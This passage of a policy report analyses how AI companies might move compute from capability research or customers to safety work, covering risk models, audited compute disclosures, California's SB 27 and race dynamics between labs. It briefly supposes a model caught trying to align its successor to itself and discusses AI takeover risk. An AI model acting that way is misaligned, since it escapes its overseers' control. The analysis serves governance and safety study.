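| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 0.041 | 2.11% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.041 | 1.18% | 0.035 |

Taking compute from customers sacrifices less in the first case, while taking it from capability research sacrifices less in the second. Anthropic's share prospectus offers some support for both. The company says demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, which suggests that customers would use any chips that research released. It also warns that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, which might happen with chips bought for training once training ends.

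The loss is the same whether extra safety compute comes from customers or from capability research if customers can use 63.5% of the company's compute after the endpoint. Customers should provide the extra compute if their share will be above this threshold, and capability research should contribute too if it will be below. The threshold depends on how much the value of customers' service rises at the endpoint. If customers go from 35.2% of the compute to 95%, that value rises by a factor of √(95/35.2), or by 64%. If they go back to 45%, it rises by only 13%. The losses are equal when the rise is 34.3%, which requires a customer share of 1.343² × 35.2%, or 63.5%.

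### What moves the threshold

A higher threshold makes capability research the better source of compute in more situations. If the threshold is above 95%, capability research is the better source however much compute customers can use, because safety research keeps the other 5%.

| Assumption changed | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
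| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Research speed is proportional to compute | 41.1% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Value of service grows with the fourth root of compute | 239.9% |
| Value of service grows with compute to the power ¾ | 42.9% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of their service, not 11.5% | 106.5% |
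| Takeoff takes 9 months | 60.6% |
| Takeoff takes 36 months | 60.9% |

A company that uses much of its compute for capability research can spare some more easily, since losing one percentage point out of 65 delays the endpoint less than losing one out of 50. Cutting research also makes more sense if most safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because extra chips then add little knowledge, while a slower pace still gives all the learning more time. A larger sacrifice favours cutting research too, because each further point taken from customers hurts them more as their share shrinks. The length of the takeoff period hardly matters, because a longer one increases both the delay from each cut to research and the time customers go without any compute they give up.

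The value of service is the weakest of these assumptions, because the square root was chosen rather than estimated. Gan cites evidence that a 1% fall in the price of AI-generated text raises its use by only slightly more than 1%. In his framework, this means that extra compute quickly stops adding much value for customers, and the threshold rises to tens of thousands of per cent. That would settle the question in favour of cutting capability research, but the estimates are short-run, and customers may find many more uses for cheap AI given time to adapt.

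### Anthropic's accounts

If taking compute from customers would cut their service by 11.5%, capability research is the better source in every case once it uses more than 64% of a company's compute. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, as described earlier. Based on that figure, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research rather than from customers, who already get less than they would buy.

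However, if safety research, free users and internal use accounted for ten percentage points of the 73%, capability research would have 63%, just under the turning point. The same accounts give at least 62% for 2025, and other estimates put research and development at about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending that year and about half of OpenAI's. So the cheaper source of compute may differ between companies and years.

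If Anthropic turns away paying customers to keep chips for research, it must value using them for research more than the revenue they would earn. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which benefits Anthropic but does little to help a regulator prevent a catastrophe. A regulator with that goal would probably trim research before rationing customers further.

### Why early safety work is worth more

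Every rule in the next table except full speed reduces customers' service by 11.5%. Where a rule has two sets of shares, the company switches from one to the other.

| Rule | Capability / safety / customers | Risk | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50 / 5 / 45 | 75.0% | None |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50 / 14.8 / 35.2 | 57.7% | None |
| Customers pay, one switch | 50 / 25.8 / 24.2, then 50 / 5 / 45 | 52.1% | None |
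| Customers pay, twelve stages | Safety starts above a third and falls to 5% | 51.0% | None |
| Research pays too, constant shares | 40.7 / 14.3 / 45 | 54.8% | 1.2 months |
| Research pays too, twelve stages | Largest research cut at the start | 50.1% | 0.5 months |

The last two rows apply if customers can use none of the compute freed at the endpoint. Even then, allowing cuts to research lowers the risk by less than three points with constant shares and by less than one point with twelve stages. Spending early lowers it by almost seven points. If customers can use all the freed compute, cutting research lowers the risk by practically nothing at this level of sacrifice.

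Safety work protects only against danger that is still to come, which early on is nearly all of it. Customers also lose less when the work is done early, because it takes fewer chips from them and those chips run weaker models. Capability rises slowly at first, so the early period lasts for most of the 18 months. By Gan's formulas, the company in the one-switch rule keeps its high safety share for about 12 months. Capability reaches its halfway point only after 15 months, and the second half, which contains three quarters of the danger, takes about three months at full speed.

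Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is a reason to spend later, since he expects safety research to achieve most once capable AI can do it. The early-spending result still holds if the productivity of safety research grows somewhat. A gradual rise could justify moving compute from customers to safety later on only if productivity grew by more than 5.5% every month and more than tripled over the whole takeoff period, and even that might not be enough. But if agents abruptly became good at conceptual alignment research, the company would have reason to raise the safety share at that point.

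The source of the compute matters more when the sacrifice is larger. If customers may lose 34.5% of their service, the best twelve-stage rule that takes compute only from them leaves a 36% risk. Cutting research as well lowers the risk to 34% if customers can use all the freed compute, and to 28% if they can use none. If customers may lose 69.1%, taking compute only from them leaves a risk of at least 30%, while also cutting research lowers it to 21% and 14.5% in the same two cases. With a sacrifice that large, most of the research cuts should come near the start, because an early delay gives knowledge more time to build up before every later level and prolongs exposure only to weak models.

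A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), considers an extreme case of putting compute into safety early, in which a company first puts all its compute into safety and then follows the full-speed schedule. Because compute quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can keep to that schedule with 12.5% of its compute in capability research instead of 50%. If the spare compute also goes to safety, the risk falls to 8%, even with safety research somewhat less productive than in the main model. But customers would receive nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of five years' service, whereas the 11.5% limit used above amounts to less than 0.4% over five years. It is also hard to see how a company without customers would pay for its chips, and the model leaves that problem out.

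### The cost of not knowing the spillover

A regulator would have to set the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan therefore tests fixed rules under 13 sets of assumptions about how productive safety research is, how well old knowledge protects against new models, and whether the research has spillover. In the ten sets without spillover, the risk under the best fixed rule is within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with constant shares.

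This doesn't make the fixed rule safe. When safety research gets 14.5% of compute, taken from customers, the risk is 31% if safety research is one and a half times as productive as in the main version, and 97% if it is a quarter as productive. The regulator can know roughly which shares to choose and still have almost no idea how dangerous the result will be.

Not knowing about spillover does more harm. In the versions that include it, a unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute does. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.5% then speeds up capability research by less than 2%, and the endpoint arrives about six days earlier. This directly raises the risk only from 58.1% to 58.7%.

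The larger loss comes from moving too little compute to safety. Customers get back roughly a third of the service they gave up because better models arrive slightly sooner. A regulator who knew this could move more compute to safety without exceeding the limit, lowering the risk to about 53%. In the worst version, the difference in risk is 5.9 percentage points. Finding out whether spillover exists would remove this loss, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce the worst case.

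These results assume that the regulator could get the information free and without error. The one-fifth figure is also an assumption, and real projects probably range from almost no spillover to a great deal. If the average were much higher than a fifth, the direct harm would grow. Still, measuring the spillover of the largest safety projects would be useful, since a few of them may use most of the safety compute.

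### What the risk figures rest on

The danger in the model is assumed rather than estimated from data. Lifland and colleagues supplied the 18 months and the 75% "for the sake of example", along with a 40% risk if outside assessors limited how much danger companies could create. Gan treats that 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and uses it to calculate the productivity of safety research. On that assumption, the best customer-funded rule leaves a 51% risk. The rule would leave 58% if the pause lowered the risk only to 50%, and 43% if the pause lowered it to 30%.

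The choice between customers and capability research as the source of compute is less sensitive to these inputs than the risk percentages are, so it is more reliable. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the best rule that takes compute from customers lowers it to 14%, but the threshold is still 63.5%, because scaling every hazard by the same factor does not change which source is better.

The model also includes only one company and represents a rival only through the 12-month limit on delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several competing companies. The single-company model measures lost service, not lost revenue, so it cannot show whether a company could afford any of these rules.

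A more worrying assumption is that danger ends at the endpoint. The reasoning is that AI able to outperform top experts could help align its successors if people still control it. If state risk instead continued at its full rate and declined only as knowledge grew, the chance of catastrophe would be 99.98% at full speed and still above 99% under the fixed rule. The threshold would rise only slightly, to 65.8%. The low risks in the tables therefore depend on people reaching the endpoint with an AI that is safe to rely on.

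### Other models of safety against consumption

Economists have more often asked how much a whole society should give up for safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value that American agencies put on a life, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. His main example assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction within ten years. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of its output every year for the ten years, even if it cares only about people alive today.

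Jones then varied the assumptions in ten million simulations. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. His model takes the development of AI as given, so all the money for safety comes from consumption and none from slowing capability research. He ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax could raise the money, but companies could respond by either serving fewer customers or doing less research.

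Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, looks at a much longer period, in which society divides its workers and scientists between consumption and safety. Consumption raises existential risk and safety work lowers it. As people get richer, additional consumption adds less to their lives while staying alive becomes more valuable, so they shift resources toward safety. Risk may therefore rise through a "time of perils" and then fall. If consumption raises risk much more strongly than safety work lowers it, a catastrophe eventually becomes unavoidable.

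In that model the share for safety rises over time, whereas in the takeoff model safety compute should shrink relative to customers' compute. Part of the difference arises because the regulator's limit gives a unit of service the same weight at every date, however much customers already have. Another part comes from the assumption that danger ends at the endpoint, which leaves less and less for new knowledge to protect. An 18-month model is more relevant to a crisis expected within two years, but winding down safety work, as that model implies, would be dangerous if the endpoint turned out not to be safe.

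*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a later version of the same work, argues that faster technological progress can lower the total risk, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. It assumes that all technologies speed up together, and acknowledges that differential technological development may reduce risk more. Moving compute from capability research to safety is an example of differential development. The risk from spending longer at a dangerous stage is the state risk in Gan's model. In that model, the extra time for learning outweighs the state risk unless safety research is very unproductive, in which case slowing capability research would by itself add to the danger.

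## How could a shift of compute be defined and checked?

A promise to shift compute to safety, whether from customers or from capability research, means little unless people agree on what counts as safety research and outsiders can check the company's records. Suppose a company uses 6 of its 100 units of research compute for safety and promises to use 20. It could move 14 units from other projects, or it could relabel 14 units of existing work as safety, such as work on making its models' answers more accurate, without changing the work. It would report 20% either way. The relabelling might not be dishonest, since much research serves both safety and capabilities.

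A promise to slow down has the same weakness. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how to carry it out, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want. He expects governments to try it anyway, and to choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. Two detailed attempts to work one out had appeared the day before he wrote.

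### An account of every chip

The AI Futures Project has a plan for compute disclosures, which are published and audited accounts of what share of its compute a company uses for each purpose. Dean and Larsen divide the work into logging, classification, publication and an outside audit.

The company first records every job that runs on its chips in a single database, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry also includes the code and data, the AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs or agents it started. These links let an auditor trace a training run launched by an agent back to its project. When a model runs for customers or staff, the company records the model, how much text it processed and whether that text was later used in training.

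The company then converts time on its different chips into a common unit, such as an hour on Nvidia's H100. This can change the result a lot. If safety researchers have 100 old chips and capability researchers have 100 new ones that are three times as fast, safety has half the chips but only a quarter of the compute. Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that advance capability and those that don't. Chips that are broken, held in reserve or not yet in service go into a separate category.

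Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks, along with the conversion ratios, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capability category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute in that category actually went to capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one capability project. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45% for one sample and 97% for six samples over twelve weeks. Readers would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capability research.

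Lifland explains that an auditor has to establish both that the company used the recorded compute as it claims and that the records cover all the compute it has. Records from the firms that sell or rent out chips could help show whether the company's records are complete. Anthropic's 6% figure, by contrast, is the company's own estimate for a single week.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in disclosures that carry penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety frameworks that California already requires, and move to financial accounts or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible. They expect the figures to improve even before an auditor checks them, because a chief executive and board who could be punished for a false number will want their own staff to check it.

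### What counts as capability research?

The other attempt, *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026), concerns the classification and starts from what the definition has to achieve. Limiting the compute for "capabilities activities" must slow AI progress substantially, even when companies adjust or redescribe their work to escape the label. Experts should also be able to agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagree about how much it advances AI.

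The simplest definition that meets these requirements counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they want companies to be able to use the remaining compute for safety, and because they want outsiders to have access to the models, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore exempt some work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", but would drop one or both exemptions if they proved too hard to judge.

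In doubtful cases, they would rather count too much compute as capability research than too little. Suppose a company may use 15 units of compute for capability research, and its auditor is unsure about projects that use another 10 units, 5 of which do advance capability. If the auditor exempts all 10, the company's real capability compute can reach 20 units, a third over the limit, which defeats the rule. If the auditor counts all 10 and the company keeps every project, it has 5 units left for other capability research, so its real total is 10, which slows the company more than intended.

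But the second mistake also does harm, because a company that must cut something will probably cut the doubtful projects that bring it no advantage, and these may be safety projects. In some versions of his model, Gan assumes that a safety project advances capability a fifth as much as ordinary capability research does. In that case, counting all the project's compute as capability research overstates its effect on capability fivefold. The projects most at risk would be those that work closely with the newest models, since their results are the easiest to use in the next one.

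The following borderline cases show how the line would work in practice:

- A customer's conversation with a model normally counts as customer service. If the company later trains on it, Dean and Larsen add that compute to the capability total.
- A staff member's coding agent counts according to what the code is for. The same agent might write a test for deception in the morning and make training cheaper in the afternoon.
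- A cheaper way to run the monitors that watch AI agents is useful for safety, but if it makes every other model cheaper to run as well, it counts as capability research.

The second case would take the most work, because agents do so much at these companies and a classifier has to infer the purpose of each job. Westover and Sheffield reduce the task by treating work that needs little compute as negligible. A researcher could have an important idea for a new training method without using any chips, but the company would normally need large experiments to test it, and those would count.

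Dean and Larsen admit there are many edge cases and that they have no precise definition. They don't think the exact line matters much, as long as a company can't use exempt compute in ways that greatly advance its models.

### A company before and after

Dean and Larsen show how the shift would change the invented company mentioned earlier (the published shares add up to slightly less than 100%).

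| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with minimal effects on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability research's share of compute falls by 45 percentage points, of which 32 go to customers and only 7 to non-capability research. The plan therefore mainly slows capability research while the company keeps earning money. Even so, compute for non-capability research almost triples, and its share of research compute rises from 6% to 37%, slightly more than the third that Bengio and colleagues called for.

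Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the takeoff by a year. The length of the delay depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute and on how fast companies add chips. Gan's formulas, in which research speed grows with the square root of compute, can be used to check the estimate. For a company that starts with 64% of its compute on capability research, they give the following delays.

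| Cap on capability research | Research speed at the start, compared with no cap | Delay at the end of the takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 71% | 4.1 months |
| 19% | 54% | 7.5 months |
| 15% | 48% | 9.1 months |
| 10% | 40% | 11.9 months |
| 5% | 28% | 17.0 months |

If research speed were instead proportional to compute, a 15% cap would cause an 11.7-month delay. If speed were proportional to the square root of compute but the company bought no more chips, the delay would be 19 months. A year is therefore a reasonable estimate, though it could easily be off by several months. All of these figures assume that the company obeys the cap from the first day of the takeoff period.

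Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. They say they published the plan quickly because the matter is urgent, and that they are not very confident in any one detail.

### How large an error would remain?

Misreporting is possible under any such scheme. Executives could deceive the auditor, staff could hide things from the executives, and honest people could drift toward whatever interpretation makes their numbers look best. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to get around it. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to evade the rules.

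How much a 6% error matters depends on the cap. If the figure means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, and by Gan's formulas the delay would shrink from 9.1 to 6.8 months. With a 5% cap, the real share could be 11%, more than twice the limit, and the delay would shrink from 17.0 to 11.2 months. The stricter cap still gains more time, but it loses more to the same error. The 6% is an estimate by the scheme's designers, and no company has tried the scheme yet.

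### Minimum shares, caps and triggers

With verified accounts, a government or group of companies could choose among several kinds of rule. One is a minimum share of compute reserved for safety, which guarantees some safety research but does not by itself slow AI development, since a company can take all of that compute from what it uses to serve customers.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues therefore paired a 25% minimum for safety research with a 70% minimum for outside customers, which leaves little for capability research. To avoid most of the problem of defining safety research, they would also require companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. Auditors would mainly check that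 the company had published the work, without having to decide what kind of research it was.

If experiments must be published, a company won't want to use its best training code in them, because competitors could read it. Its safety researchers might then study older or simpler systems and learn less about the newest ones. Lifland and colleagues would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask the auditors for others. They would start with a minimum of only 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. If the work turned out to be mostly about safety, the minimum would rise to 25%. They recommend trying out a minimum of 5 to 20% straight away, because working out the details of publication will take practice.

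A cap on capability research directly limits the speed of progress, but a company could obey it by giving all the freed compute to customers and none to safety. The essay *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on total research compute as the first of several layers of restrictions. It argues for the cap partly by pointing to significant drawbacks in the familiar alternatives, such as taxes on AI-generated text, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training.

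Any fixed share, whether a cap or a minimum, gains most of its time too early, an objection Lifland and colleagues raise to their own proposal. Under Gan's formulas, a 15% cap gains nine months, but more than eight of them come before capability reaches the halfway point of the takeoff period. The second half, which contains most of the danger, lasts only about three weeks longer. Safety researchers can still learn during the early months, but developers' AI assistants are most capable, and most dangerous, near the end.

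One answer is a rule that becomes stricter as AI improves. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes an "if-then" version. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move resources from that research to serving users, developing applications or making further automation safer. Companies below the thresholds would not have to change anything, so people who doubt that the danger is near should find the rule easier to accept.

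The online author ptd (2026) proposes a more specific trigger in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd takes the 25% from nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of the capital cost, and chose 205 by comparing damage. The most harmful AI attack so far, by ptd's estimate, cost about $3 to 6 billion when the best public model scored 169, while the Chernobyl disaster cost about $700 billion. If danger doubles every five points, it grows about 150-fold between 169 and 205, which would turn $3 to 6 billion into roughly $440 to 880 billion.

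The doubling rule is very crude, as ptd acknowledges, and the share of a power plant's cost that goes to safety is weak evidence about how much compute alignment needs. The trigger of 205 also comes late. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything at about 210, only five points higher. In Gan's model it is better to spend on safety early, and a company that waited for the trigger would do the opposite. But ptd doesn't regard 25% as enough. ptd hopes that companies might agree to a modest, concrete demand, and that it would prepare them for a stricter one.

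Lifland and colleagues propose another rule that tightens automatically. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster AI progresses, the further such a model falls behind the latest one, so the rule slows research most when the danger is growing fastest. Someone who doubts that AI will soon improve itself rapidly has less reason to oppose the rule, because they should expect nine-month-old models to be nearly as good as the latest ones and the rule to have little effect. Verified accounts would still be necessary, because an auditor can confirm which models a company uses for research only if the records cover all its chips.

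The most ambitious of the August proposals limits risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep it below about 1% a month. This is not a cautious limit, since if three companies each ran that risk, the combined chance of a takeover would reach 40% in about 17 months. But it has the advantage that a company could meet it by using safer methods as well as by slowing down. For example, if staff caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, withdrawing that model would lower the assessed risk far more than slightly delaying the next one's training.

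But the estimates would depend on judgement, and companies would press the assessors for low ones. A government could also use them to punish a company it disliked. A compute share is a cruder measure of danger, but it is the same for every company and much easier to check, so it's the better choice for a rule that has to work within months.

### From proposal to law

Some of these ideas have reached the people who would have to apply them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including outside auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These inside evaluators could also audit a company's compute.

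On December 8, 2026, Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill in California, SB 27, that would cap the share of compute a company may use for frontier AI research. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a very large model. The bill would also make these companies wait before using a new model for their own research and require them to publish their compute shares. From July 2027, a state agency could also set a minimum share for safety. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and have advised one of its sponsors.

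The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage for the cap or the length of the waiting period. Both would take effect on April 1, 2027, but independent checks of the published shares would become compulsory only on October 1, 2028. The regulator could not audit the shares before then, so companies would report on themselves for the first 18 months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that surpasses the best human researchers is May 2027, and his co-forecasters' medians fall later that year. If they are right, the first compulsory audit would come about a year too late to check the most important figures.

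## Can one company make the shift alone?

A law such as SB 27 would bind every large developer it covers at once. Without one, rivals may not follow a company that moves compute from capability research to safety. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so difficult.

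### When restraint pays

Suppose two companies each decide whether to shift compute to safety or keep racing. Each values a future it leads at 100, a future its rival leads at 40, a future they lead together at 70, and a catastrophe at 0. If both shift, they share the lead and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so the expected value for each is 0.9 × 70, or 63. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

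The payoffs also depend on how dangerous racing is. In the "lower danger" column, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the first company wins by racing and 30% if its rival does, because each company thinks it is more careful than the other. In the "higher danger" column, the chances are 50% and 60%.

| First company | Second company | First company's payoff, lower danger | First company's payoff, higher danger |
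|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Shifts | 63 | 63 |
| Races | Shifts | 80 | 50 |
| Shifts | Races | 28 | 16 |
| Races | Races | 54 | 33 |

When the danger is lower, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 54, although both would prefer 63. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as one.

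When the danger is higher, a company still does better by racing if its rival races, but it does better by shifting if its rival shifts. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The probabilities in that column come from a later essay by Carlsmith, which uses them for a race between two countries. The payoffs are invented. Carlsmith argues that people too readily assume a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a company doesn't need a penalty to keep it from racing if it expects its rival to hold back.

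With the higher-danger payoffs, a company should shift if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. A prediction that rivals will race can therefore be self-fulfilling. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues similarly against racing, on the grounds that it makes opponents more likely to race too.

But companies don't agree on the danger. If its rival shifts, a company still does better by racing whenever it puts its own chance of causing a catastrophe below 37%. A company that puts that chance at 5% will race even if all the others stop, and Carlsmith warns that such a company may not want a joint slowdown at all.

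### What race models find

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues used a model to show how the value of arriving first can lead AI developers to give up safety for speed. For example, suppose that skipping a safety test raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, but also raises the chance of a disaster that ruins everyone from 5% to 10%. If the winner takes everything, skipping the test raises the team's expected payoff from 0.475 to 0.54 of the prize. But if the runner-up earns 80% as much as the winner, skipping it lowers the expected payoff from 0.855 to 0.828.

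Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues added market structure to this kind of model in 2026. They found that dividing an industry's fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources toward speed.

Gan extends his takeoff model to three companies that compete for a commercial prize. When they race, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the risk is 75%, the same as at full speed in his single-company model. If one rule set the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the takeoff period would last 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. That pace is close to a halt, because by the formula for arrival dates used earlier, each company would give capability research only about 0.06% of its compute. The gap between 18 and 69 months reflects how far competition pulls the companies from their own common interest, but 69 months is not a sensible target for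 a regulator, because the joint payoff leaves out what customers lose by waiting.

The prize for coming first accounts for most of that pull. At the racing pace, a month's delay by all three companies would lower the total hazard by 0.083, and a month's delay by one would lower it by about a third as much, 0.028. Because companies discount the future only slightly, waiting a month lowers a company's payoff by just 0.25%, and without the prize it would gladly wait. However, Gan chose the strength of the prize rather than measuring it, and he set it so that companies would choose to use half their compute for capability research. This result therefore depends on the speed and danger he assumed.

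When one company adopts the slow pace in this model, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan assumes that each company creates a third of the danger, so it is possible to estimate the risk if the others do not respond at all:

| Companies that adopt the slow pace | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One | 61% |
| Two | 39% |
| All three | 4% |

One company's restraint would still lower the risk by 14 percentage points, which is a lot for a single decision. But the third company to slow down lowers it by 35 points, so most of the benefit comes from getting everyone to join. The calculation also treats all companies as equally careful, so if the one that slows down was the most careful, the risk falls by less than the table shows.

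Rules that don't limit speed reduce the risk less. If every company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety but could otherwise race, the risk would fall only to 53.6%. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. The audits may make development safer, but each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

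If all three companies published all their capability research immediately, the race between them would, in theory, end. None could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its findings added, so all three would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two competing companies would stop development. In their model, a company continues as long as another month of development raises its profits by a larger percentage than the monthly risk of a disaster that ends all profits. If development adds 3% a month to profits, the company continues when the risk is 1% but would stop once it reaches 3%, even if its rival's technology stood still. If each company can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither goes past this point,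 because each knows its rival will see it stop and then stop too.

This fails when companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A company that stops then gives up profits while its rival, not yet knowing, carries on. With long enough delays, both may race until disaster strikes, even though both would rather stop. Both also race to disaster if each thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. With moderate trust, they may either race or stop at once, and faster detection can do harm because it tempts each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Audited compute accounts would provide information about whether a rival has stopped, but they may have to be very quick to help. In the model, stopping is permanent, whereas a real company could restart its research.

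People may race even when the risks should deter them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which AI models play the same game, describes the rules. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Each unsafe choice raises the player's risk of losing all winnings at the end.

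Fernández Domingos and Han had expected the level of risk to affect behaviour, but the data did not support this, and the players' attitudes to risk didn't explain their choices either. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. A laboratory game is very different from decision-making in a company, but the result suggests that a leading company can't rely on fear of catastrophe to slow its rivals down, especially if those rivals are trailing.

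### Spending a lead

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a company can slow down alone. It can "burn a lead", using the time it is ahead to work on safety without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race, accept that others will overtake it, and perhaps keep publishing safety research that everyone can use.

How much alignment work a company can do with a lead depends on how long the lead lasts. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), an anonymous critique, describes Anthropic's apparent strategy as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead to work on alignment. The critic expects that lead to last less than a month.

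A company with even a one-month lead could shift substantially toward safety research by spreading the delay over the whole takeoff period. By Gan's formulas, accepting a one-month delay would let it cut the compute for capability research by about 16% throughout the 18 months. If it starts with Anthropic's reported division of research compute, safety's share would rise from 6% to about 21%. Raising that share to a third would delay the company by about two months. But the company would have used up its lead by the end, when Carlsmith expects extra time to be most valuable.

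A company that acts alone may also lead others to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead gives a company this influence but also accelerates the field.

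In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and later that month the White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The timing doesn't prove that one caused the other. Hosting evaluators also takes very little compute, so rivals who copy that may still refuse to copy a large cut in capability research.

The case against acting alone is that safety costs money and time that only a leader can afford. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies can reduce the danger by monitoring their training more closely or delaying it when something looks risky, but that they need a lead and some market power to do so. If the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. A company that loses customers also has less money for safety research and less influence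 over policy. Decker doesn't think AI could kill everyone within the next three years, so he sees less reason to hurry. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.)

### The dispute over "Against SURA"

In early November 2026, these arguments became a public dispute over a post by Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Alexander opposes a position he calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". As he describes it, SURA holds that companies that take alignment seriously must stop whether or not the race goes on without them, that their employees should quit, including those who work on alignment, and that countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do.

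Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarizes Alexander's argument before replying to it. Alexander's "Plan A" is a global pause, which he supports but thinks unlikely. "Plan C" applies if there is no such pause. In the version Alexander wants to keep possible, careful companies build a lead, pause together shortly before AI becomes extremely dangerous, and concentrate on alignment. They release their system just before less careful companies catch up. Alexander objects that SURA sacrifices this plan for a better chance of a global pause.

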